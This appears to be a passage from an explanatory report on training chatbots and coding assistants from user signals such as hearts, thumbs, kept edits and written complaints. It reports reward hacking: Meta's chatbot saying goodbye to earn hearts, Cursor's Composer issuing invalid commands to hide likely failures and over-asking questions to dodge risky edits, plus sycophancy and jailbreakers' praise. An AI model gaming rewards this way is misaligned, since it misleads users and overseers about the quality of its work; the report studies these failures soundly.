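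The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs, adding a separate route for serious problems, stating what the user is rating, and explaining how the company will use the feedback. These are plausible improvements, but the researchers asked only thirteen people to imagine problems, so we can't tell from the study how often such misunderstandings occur in daily use. All thirteen were eBay users aged 36 to 70, and five used its AI features less than once a year. The study also did not test whether a better form produces a better model. eBay funded the work, employed two of the four authors and reviewed the manuscript, but the outside researchers ran and analysed the user tests.

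### Legal rights over a rating

European data-protection law gives users rights beyond the settings a company offers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, people can object when a company uses their personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent. Google relies on this ground when it uses Gemini chats and feedback to improve its models. If someone objects, a company must stop using their data this way unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. People can also ask a company to erase their data in certain circumstances, including after a successful objection.

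These rights are easiest to exercise while the data is still linked to the user. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, so it does not delete them when the user deletes their activity. Anthropic also removes the user's ID from feedback before using it. This protects users' privacy during review, but makes it harder for the company to find and erase one person's conversation later.

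A conversation is harder to remove once a model has been trained on it. Training adjusts an enormous number of weights slightly for each example, so engineers can't remove the bread conversation as a separate entry. Deleting the stored text leaves the weights unchanged, and the surest way to remove its influence is to train again without it. Anthropic and Meta say only that they will leave deleted conversations out of future training. Regulators can demand more. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it. As of 2025, however, it had not required this of a large developer of language models.

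Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. A recruitment tool could create this risk if it learned from the choices of managers who mostly saw the candidates it had recommended. An ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk under the Act, and the rule gives users no say over how a company weighs their ratings. For uses such as recruitment, the rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone that to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

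## Can clicks and reactions serve as a reward?

Besides rating answers, users send a heart, abandon a conversation, or keep the code an assistant wrote. A company can train a model, called a user signal model, to predict one of these actions and use the prediction as a reward, much as it would use a reward model trained on annotators' choices. A user signal model needs no paid labelling, and it learns from the people who use the product. But people click, reply and leave for many reasons besides the quality of the answer.

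### Two early attempts

eBay used to translate English product titles into Spanish by machine and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, gathered ratings for 69,412 titles and asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of them again. The two sets of ratings were uncorrelated. One title, for bush bean seeds, averaged 1 star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. Shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience with eBay. The experts barely agreed with one another either, so the task itself was probably part of the problem. Training on the stars gave the same translation quality as training on randomised stars, and neither improved on the system the researchers started with.

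Search queries worked better. When shoppers searched in Spanish, eBay translated their queries into English to find products, then translated the product titles back into Spanish. If someone searched for "candado" (a lock) and clicked on a title that said "cerradura", the researchers knew that the shopper would have used "candado". They rewarded the system for using the shoppers' words, and the match between titles and queries rose from 63% to 68%. A standard measure of translation quality rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The original system had scored 28.4, but most of the improvement over that score came from training on product titles, which required no feedback.

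With chatbots, the obvious signal is whether the user replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2024) took 3.1 million messages from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot and labelled each by what the user did next. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies and the classifier picked one, so the chatbot's weights never changed. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones.

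Choosing the messages most likely to get any reply made the chatbot no better and raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, since people also reply when provoked. Aiming for replies of at least 20 words gave the best result with crowdworkers, a 12-point lead over the ordinary chatbot, but raised the share of unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5%. Aiming for joyful replies of at least five words gave a 9.5-point lead and halved the share of controversial messages to 8.5%. This looks like the best option, though Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or someone's bad day.

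### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a message to add a heart. The heart falls somewhere between explicit and implicit feedback, because the user sends it deliberately but may mean it as a friendly reply rather than a judgment of the message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts and is one of the fullest public accounts of the method.

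To choose a signal, the researchers first compared how well hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs each predicted that a new user would still be active in the second week, after adjusting for first-day use. Hearts had the strongest positive link. People who already like the chatbot are more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so this link does not show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

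The team then assembled a training set of a million examples, 10% of which had hearts. Only about 0.1% of all messages get a heart, so a random million would have contained about 1,000, and a model that always predicted "no heart" would have been right 99.9% of the time. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none.

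The user signal model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a new final layer that puts out a probability p. Its loss for each example is

−log(p) if the message got a heart, and −log(1 − p) if it did not

If the score p is 0.3, a heart gives a loss of 1.20 and no heart gives 0.36. Hearts are 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of a heart, and the scores are only useful for comparing answers. The formula also counts the lack of a heart against an answer, although nearly all good answers get none.

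A heart or thumbs-up rates a single answer rather than comparing two. To find out how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of preference comparisons from Anthropic, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and labelled the remaining one good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. Like the KTO experiments, however, this one did not use real users' reactions.

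The finished model predicted hearts well, scoring a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. The researchers also ran it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average scores correlated closely (0.95) with the changes in hearts seen in A/B tests. Meta could therefore use the model to screen a new version before release, even without using it for training. But the model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it gave justified refusals low scores because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

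In the last step, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drift. Reward models trained on annotators' judgements scored helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts. The hearts model scored answers to prompts from real users. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

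### What a 28% rise amounts to

Meta then gave each version to a random group of users, with at least a million prompts per group. The table combines the results of that test with scores on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
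| Answers containing "bye", per million | 7,200 | 20,000 | 28,000 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% rise is 280 extra hearts per million prompts, and under every version more than 99.8% of prompts got no heart. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 187 to 374. For the version with the lower weight, it runs from 7 to 187, so its lower end is barely above zero. Both intervals were calculated as if every prompt were independent. But one person sends many prompts and may send many hearts, so the real uncertainty is greater, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

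The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained model therefore said goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but "bye" was already almost three times as common at the lower one.

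Saying "bye" more often probably earned few extra hearts. With a weight of 0.3, the model said it about 20,800 more times per million answers, while hearts rose by about 280 per million. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely as average to get a heart, the additional ones would account for only about 21 of those 280 hearts. Most of the rise probably came from a general change in tone. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

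Training on hearts lowered the helpfulness score by 0.07 at the lower weight and 0.25 at the higher one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these differences suggest that an annotator would prefer a typical answer from the version trained without hearts about 52% and 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but the gain in hearts was even smaller. The researchers describe the drops as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are easy to misread because only differences between reward scores are meaningful.

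For future work, the researchers suggest a design that might be better: rewarding a response for being likely to receive a heart only when its helpfulness score is already high. A farewell could then earn that reward when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello.

### Why Meta's character chatbots still rely on annotators

Another Meta team gave user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated aim was to increase engagement, and it measured the breadth and depth of engagement in week-long A/B tests. Breadth is how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and depth is how much people used the product if they used it at all.

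Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased both breadth and depth. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Better rewards explain only part of these gains, because some versions also added features. For example, letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7% on its own. These measures also don't show whether people benefited from spending more time with the characters.

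Version 12 was the exception. Before each release, the team checked how often its reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's. For successful versions, the figure was usually between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Despite the high figure on user prompts, breadth was flat with real users (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

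The team now tries to keep this win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and engagement recovered, though three releases are weak evidence for an exact threshold. The gap between the two sets of prompts seems a more useful warning, because a real improvement should usually show up in both. Version 12 also used far too many emojis, but that probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%.

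Throughout, the main reward came from annotators, who compared two replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta's goal was engagement, and it considered annotators' choices a cleaner measure of that than users' clicks. Both replies answered the same message, and the team could discard pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. Annotators were not very consistent, though. The reward models matched a single annotator's choice only about 60% of the time, rising to about 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

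The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

One problem is that feedback is delayed. Users tend to click thumbs-up on the final answer and ignore a clarifying question, even when the question made the good answer possible, so a model trained on their clicks learns to favour long answers over questions. Another problem is that thumbs-ups cluster at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes. This encourages flattery, and Nie and colleagues link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

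The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies with what people are doing. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive and only 50% in image generation. A model could then predict ratings fairly well by recognising the activity, while giving a good and a bad reply to the same message nearly the same score. Finally, the models relied too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. A user who has been happy for ten messages will probably like the eleventh, regardless of its content. Both problems cast some doubt on the 85% accuracy of the hearts model, since that test compared messages from different conversations.

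Meta still uses the signals to help choose training examples. For each user's message, the system generates several replies and ranks them, mainly by using a reward model trained on annotators' judgments. Predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up also affect the ranking, and the top reply becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. This is safer than using these predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, because they can only help choose among replies that an existing model already writes, rather than pushing the model further in the same direction at every step.

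Users affected the model more through what they wrote. In one test, the team trained two models from the same starting point, one on recent messages to the current model and the other on messages to older versions. The first had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The newer messages produced these gains without any user judgments.

### Why a kept edit says more than a heart

Programming offers a better signal because people use the assistant's output. If a programmer keeps a piece of code, it was probably at least good enough to work with.

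The code editor Cursor has used this for its Tab feature, which suggests the next change as someone types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or simply carries on. In 2025 the feature was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

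0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 25.

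Acceptance can still be a misleading measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tried to maximise Copilot's acceptance rate, which can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. People readily accept a closing bracket, but it saves them almost no work. GitHub therefore began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. Its next model increased that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version had learned to pad its suggestions with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

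Cursor later applied its approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that took about five hours, so Cursor could release a new version several times a day. Cursor collected billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turned their responses into rewards, and adjusted all the model's weights. It then ran a set of tests on the new version and released it if nothing had got significantly worse.

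Reinforcement learning estimates how to improve a model from the results of that model's own actions. Once the weights change, the old sessions show how people responded to a slightly different model, so the estimate becomes less reliable. Frequent releases reduce this problem by keeping the model people use close to the one being trained. They also shorten the wait between a user's action and its effect on the product from months to hours.

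In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are smaller than Meta's 28%, but they are in measures much closer to what the user wanted.

Composer still learned two ways to game the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so the failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as bad results.

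The model's other, subtler trick was to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1, and a question earns 0. On a task with a 40% chance of success, an attempt has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better. At the same odds, asking again would still be better, however clear the request had become. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A reward of 0 for doing nothing was intended in Tab, where nobody had asked for a suggestion, but Composer's users had asked for the work.

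This is the opposite of what happened with Meta's characters, where user signals discouraged clarifying questions. Neither group of users had expressed a general view about such questions. Both results depended on when the company recorded a reaction and which message it credited.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also more likely to be caught, because people trying to finish a job will notice when the model stops helping. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less so for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year or an edit that someone kept without reading. Longer tasks may help because the user judges finished work, though each judgement takes longer to arrive.

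Even at Cursor, user signals supplemented other training. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for code that is correct, concise and well engineered. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (The Information, *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*), and the tool became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July, describes training the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how programmers work with AI, as well as reinforcement learning on specially built problems. It does not mention live updates.

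### What makes a signal usable

Han and colleagues recommend training on signals that are plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Heart reactions met all three conditions, but a chatbot trained on them still said goodbye too often, so more conditions are needed.

Most importantly, the signal should depend on whether the answer did its job. Shoppers' search words revealed something about the translation, while their star ratings might have been about the photograph. It also helps if users produce the signal as part of their normal work. Users eventually keep, change or delete every edit, so a company learns something even from people who would never click a rating button. With heart reactions, it has to guess what the lack of a reaction means in 99.9% of cases.

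The reward must also cover everything the model can do, including asking a question, refusing, or ending the conversation. If the reward never penalizes one of these actions, the model will probably learn to overuse it. Someone also needs to check the results against a measure the model was not trained on. Meta caught the goodbyes by reading answers, and Cursor noticed the questions because it tracked how often Composer edited code.

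Few signals meet all these conditions. A weaker signal can still help to compare versions or choose training examples, where its errors do less damage than they would if the model were trained to maximize it for thousands of steps. Hearts and thumbs-ups in most chatbots are probably best used this way. Outside programming, a company seldom sees how an answer worked out. For example, when someone asks about dense bread, the company can't see how the next loaf turns out. The nearest equivalent to a kept edit is a message the next day saying that the bread was dense again.

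## Can a model learn from what users write next?

A user who gets a vague answer about dense bread may ignore the rating buttons and type "No, I mean why is my loaf heavy in the middle?" Researchers use the term "naturally occurring feedback" for judgements that users express in conversation without being asked. Some of it is explicit, such as a complaint or thanks, and some is implicit, such as asking the same question again. A written reply can also explain what was wrong, which a heart or a thumbs-down cannot. But someone has to find the feedback among millions of ordinary messages and decide whether the user was right.

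### Five kinds of reply

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides such replies into five categories. For each category, the table gives an invented example based on the bread question and the number of cases the researchers found in a sample of real chats.

| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Why is my loaf heavy in the middle?" | 37 |
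| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I said sourdough, not soda bread." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure? How long should it rise?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

The first four count as negative. A request for clarification is the mildest of them, since it suggests that the answer was on the right track but left something out.

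The sample came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223, 77 (about a third) contained feedback. A second person read some of the same conversations, and the two agreed fairly well on which replies were feedback. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

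To search the whole collection, the researchers gave another language model, Mixtral, the five definitions and a conversation, and told it to copy out any feedback and name the category. A script then discarded any quotations that did not appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled sample, Mixtral returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (43% precision), and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. But it never labelled praise as a complaint or the reverse, and many of its errors were debatable. When the researchers removed the definitions and asked only for signs of satisfaction, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the hand labels.

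This method extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the full collection, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the imbalance is natural, because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it.

They then trained three models that had only been pretrained on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained versions to the originals 69% to 81.5% of the time. Some of that gain would be expected from almost any chat data, because the models had no training beyond pretraining. To test this, the researchers trained the largest model on random chats instead. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred that version to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. Adding complaints, using KTO, raised the figure to 79%, so the feedback itself added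 perhaps four percentage points.

### How common it is depends on who counts

Much of the later research uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) consider WildChat closer to everyday use than LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many visitors had come to test the models. They labelled every user message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations and 74 from LMSYS, and found feedback in more than half of those messages.

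*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result from the same source. A language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and 82% expressed no clear judgement, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Complaints are even less common in WildFeedback, a dataset made by having GPT-4 label WildChat conversations. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 12% of the dataset's 88,920 conversations contain dissatisfaction and 5% contain satisfaction.

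Most of the gap probably comes from how feedback is defined. If someone asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?", Liu and colleagues count the second message as feedback, because the first chart fell short of what the person wanted. It could equally be the next step in the work. A developer who trains on such messages has to choose between these interpretations, and that choice determines whether the first chart counts as a failure in training.

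### Good refusals and bad praise

Peng and colleagues used WildChat replies to train a reward model. A language model sorted the replies into five levels of satisfaction, and the researchers discarded the middle one, "neutral ambiguity", once they had recovered some likely praise from it. This left about 186,000 answers with labels from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

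1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6. No annotator compared any answers, yet the 8-billion-parameter version did better than much larger conventional reward models on a test of whether a reward model can ignore superficial style. It scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best of the other models. It did worse on some other tests, including RewardBench, where it scored 86% and the best conventional model scored 95%. With the same amount of data, reward models also did better when the replies came from ten times as many people.

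Users rarely give hearts to refusals and often complain about them, even when the refusals are right. The researchers used a model to find complaints about justified refusals and corrected about 572 labels, or roughly 0.3% of the dataset. Without these corrections, a smaller version of their reward model preferred a justified refusal 28.5% of the time, down from 90%. It also preferred helpful answers to harmless questions more often, 97% of the time instead of 72%, which suggests that it had learned to score refusals of any kind lower.

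Praise has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were jailbreaking, or trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, and the praise was part of the attempt. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers, so they explain few complaints overall, but a small number of misleading labels can do a lot of damage when they are all wrong in the same direction.

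### The dispute over noise

The wording of a complaint might be more useful than the fact that someone complained. Liu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to prompts that had led to complaints. They gave it only the original prompt in one condition, and added the first answer and the user's complaint in the other. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 answers of each kind. For comparison, they also trained them on new answers to randomly chosen prompts.

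The table shows the results for prompts from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more complicated requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, no complaint shown | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
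| Complaint prompts, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Complaint prompts, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. They concluded that the signal was noisy.

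Wang and colleagues had more success on WildBench with a different method. They gave the model being trained an answer that a user had complained about, along with the complaint, and asked it to write a better one. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the new answer to the original. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Training the model to imitate answers that had satisfied users instead lowered its score to 37.9, perhaps because those answers came from older models. So complaints may be more useful for showing a model what to avoid than for producing an answer to copy.

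In September 2026, the researchers behind the five categories responded to the criticism that user feedback is noisy. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback improves answers and that AI judges miss the improvement. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise the answer each user had complained about, once with the complaint and once without. With the complaint, the share of revised answers that fixed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

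A stronger model then judged the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It chose the one written without feedback 55% of the time for the large model and 52% for the small one, with some ties. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Revisions written without feedback tended to change the style more, and the judge seems to have favored their polish.

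The fix rates call for some caution. A language model scored them too, by checking whether each revision did what the complaint asked, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. When people checked 63 of the model's verdicts on real conversations, their agreement with it was not far above chance (a kappa of 0.24). Doing what a user asks also does not always make an answer more accurate.

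Their other experiment is more convincing. The researchers had a model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and programming. One error changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. People agreed closely with the scoring model on whether a revision had repaired the planted error (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the large model's repair rate from 86% to 96%, and in a smaller test, just the word "wrong" raised it to 90%. When only the revision with feedback had repaired the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. The judge also did worse on errors that a similar model had failed to find on its own, which makes sense, since a judge that can't detect an error has no reason to prefer the answer without it.

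This weakens the case against feedback but does not fully explain the earlier results. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and training on complaints raised one score while lowering the other. A general bias against answers written with feedback would have lowered both. The bias might be stronger on harder questions, or the training might really have made the models worse at them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model, so their study can't show which explanation is right.

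They also filtered the users' complaints in a way that Liu and colleagues did not. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction helps that person but would spoil the recipe for most others. A model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as something that would improve the answer for another user with the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications they checked. Training a shared model on unfiltered complaints may therefore teach it one person's taste or circumstances about half the time. Both sides could be right, because a complaint is good evidence of what one user wanted but much weaker evidence of what everyone wants.

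### "I said YES or NO only"

Most of these methods first turn a user's reply into a label or a rewritten answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on the reply itself. A chatbot can usually correct itself after the user complains, so the method aims to make the model behave from the start as it would have if it had known what the user would say.

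In their example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The method runs the model over its original answer twice, once as before and once with the user's objection added to the prompt as a hint. Each token then receives a credit:

credit = log(probability with the user's reply in view / probability without it)

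If the model originally gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it only 0.03 with the objection in its context, the comma's credit is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.77, its credit is about +0.1. Training makes tokens with negative credit less likely and those with positive credit more likely, so the model learns to keep the "YES" and drop what followed it. This procedure needs no reward model or annotators. It is called self-distillation because distillation means training one model to imitate another, and here the model is trained to imitate its own predictions made with the objection in context.

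In principle, it also does not need anyone to sort feedback from ordinary conversation. When the researchers followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the credits were close to zero throughout, because the question was unrelated to the email. When the user instead asked for a more formal version, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received large negative credits.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard mathematics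 and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suspect that weaker models are less able to work out what a user's reply implies.

When the researchers trained the smaller model to copy the answers in the logs, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, its AlpacaEval win rate halved to 18.9%, so the gains did not come from imitating those answers. Filtering did help. When trained on a random selection of WildChat conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model gained less, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

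The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a simulation, a language model played a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model's summaries beat the original's more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. After 200 exchanges, they did so more than 95% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the adapted model soon adjusted. In a longer test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. But the same language model both played the user and judged the results, and the simulated user's preferences were far more consistent than most people's.

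Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever the user privately wants. This is a reason to expect the method to work, but it is also worrying because, as they acknowledge, the method cannot by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Corrections for everyone, requests from one person

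The formal email raises the vegan pasta problem again, since plenty of people are happy with "Hey". Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address this by splitting each reply into its separate points and asking how each one relates to the original request. They use three labels:

- A "fix" is something every acceptable answer would have to do, such as getting a fact right or keeping to a length the user had already set.
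- A "spec" is a compatible extra that only some acceptable answers would include, such as explaining an idea with a kitchen analogy.
- "Null" covers everything else, including new requests and remarks too vague to act on.

A single message can contain all three. In real feedback from WildChat, about 19% of the points were fixes, 43% were specs and 38% were null. If these labels are roughly right, fewer than one point in five should change how the model behaves for everyone.

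The method trains two adapters on the same base model. The first learns the fixes by self-distillation and writes the answer. The second learns from the specs to judge whether an answer to a request is missing some extra. If so, it writes a short instruction and the first adapter revises the answer. The second adapter usually leaves the answer alone, and on IFEval it led to changes in about 13% of answers. Training it only on examples that needed a change cut the IFEval score from 69.7% to 57.6%, because it began prompting changes to answers that had already followed the instructions.

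Sending fixes and specs through a single adapter also did worse, but only by about two points on each test. The advantage over ordinary self-distillation, which uses the whole reply at once, was clearer. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, ordinary self-distillation barely changed an 8-billion-parameter model's score (49.2 to 49.6) and slightly lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's, while Li and colleagues' method raised them by 6.7 and 3.4 points. The gains were smaller with real feedback. The 14-billion-parameter model's win rate, measured by a reward model trained on users' replies, rose by only about one point.

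One reason may be that simulated users give more helpful feedback than real users. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, actionable and supported by a diagnosis of the problem. Simulated feedback met all four conditions in 97% of tasks, and real feedback did in 50%. The gap remained when they compared similar kinds of task. Results from simulated users, including the personalisation test above, are therefore likely to overstate how well the method works.

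### Lessons learned overnight

A company that trains on user replies would probably do so repeatedly. Each version would produce the answers that the next one learns from, so small errors could build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this in 127 simulated runs lasting from several days to a year. A small Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked on 30 tasks a day. A judge picked the attempts that seemed successful, and each night the system trained an adapter to repeat them. Within most experiments, only the judge's method of choosing varied.

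In the first experiments the model shopped in a simulated online store. When the judge knew the true result of each purchase, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week but only 27 after two. In year-long runs, models that could see the user's comments when judging themselves ended with an average score of 5. The models mostly learned to finish the purchase, and those whose scores collapsed had usually stopped buying anything.

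Kongsilp then built a separate model to judge from shoppers' replies whether they were satisfied. This judge did not change during a run, so the shopping model could not influence it. But it sometimes mistook politeness for satisfaction. One shopper who had asked for men's loafers and got nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The judge gave this reply the top score, so the shopping model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. In three of five runs, the shopping model collapsed after the first night, having learned from one to three such messages.

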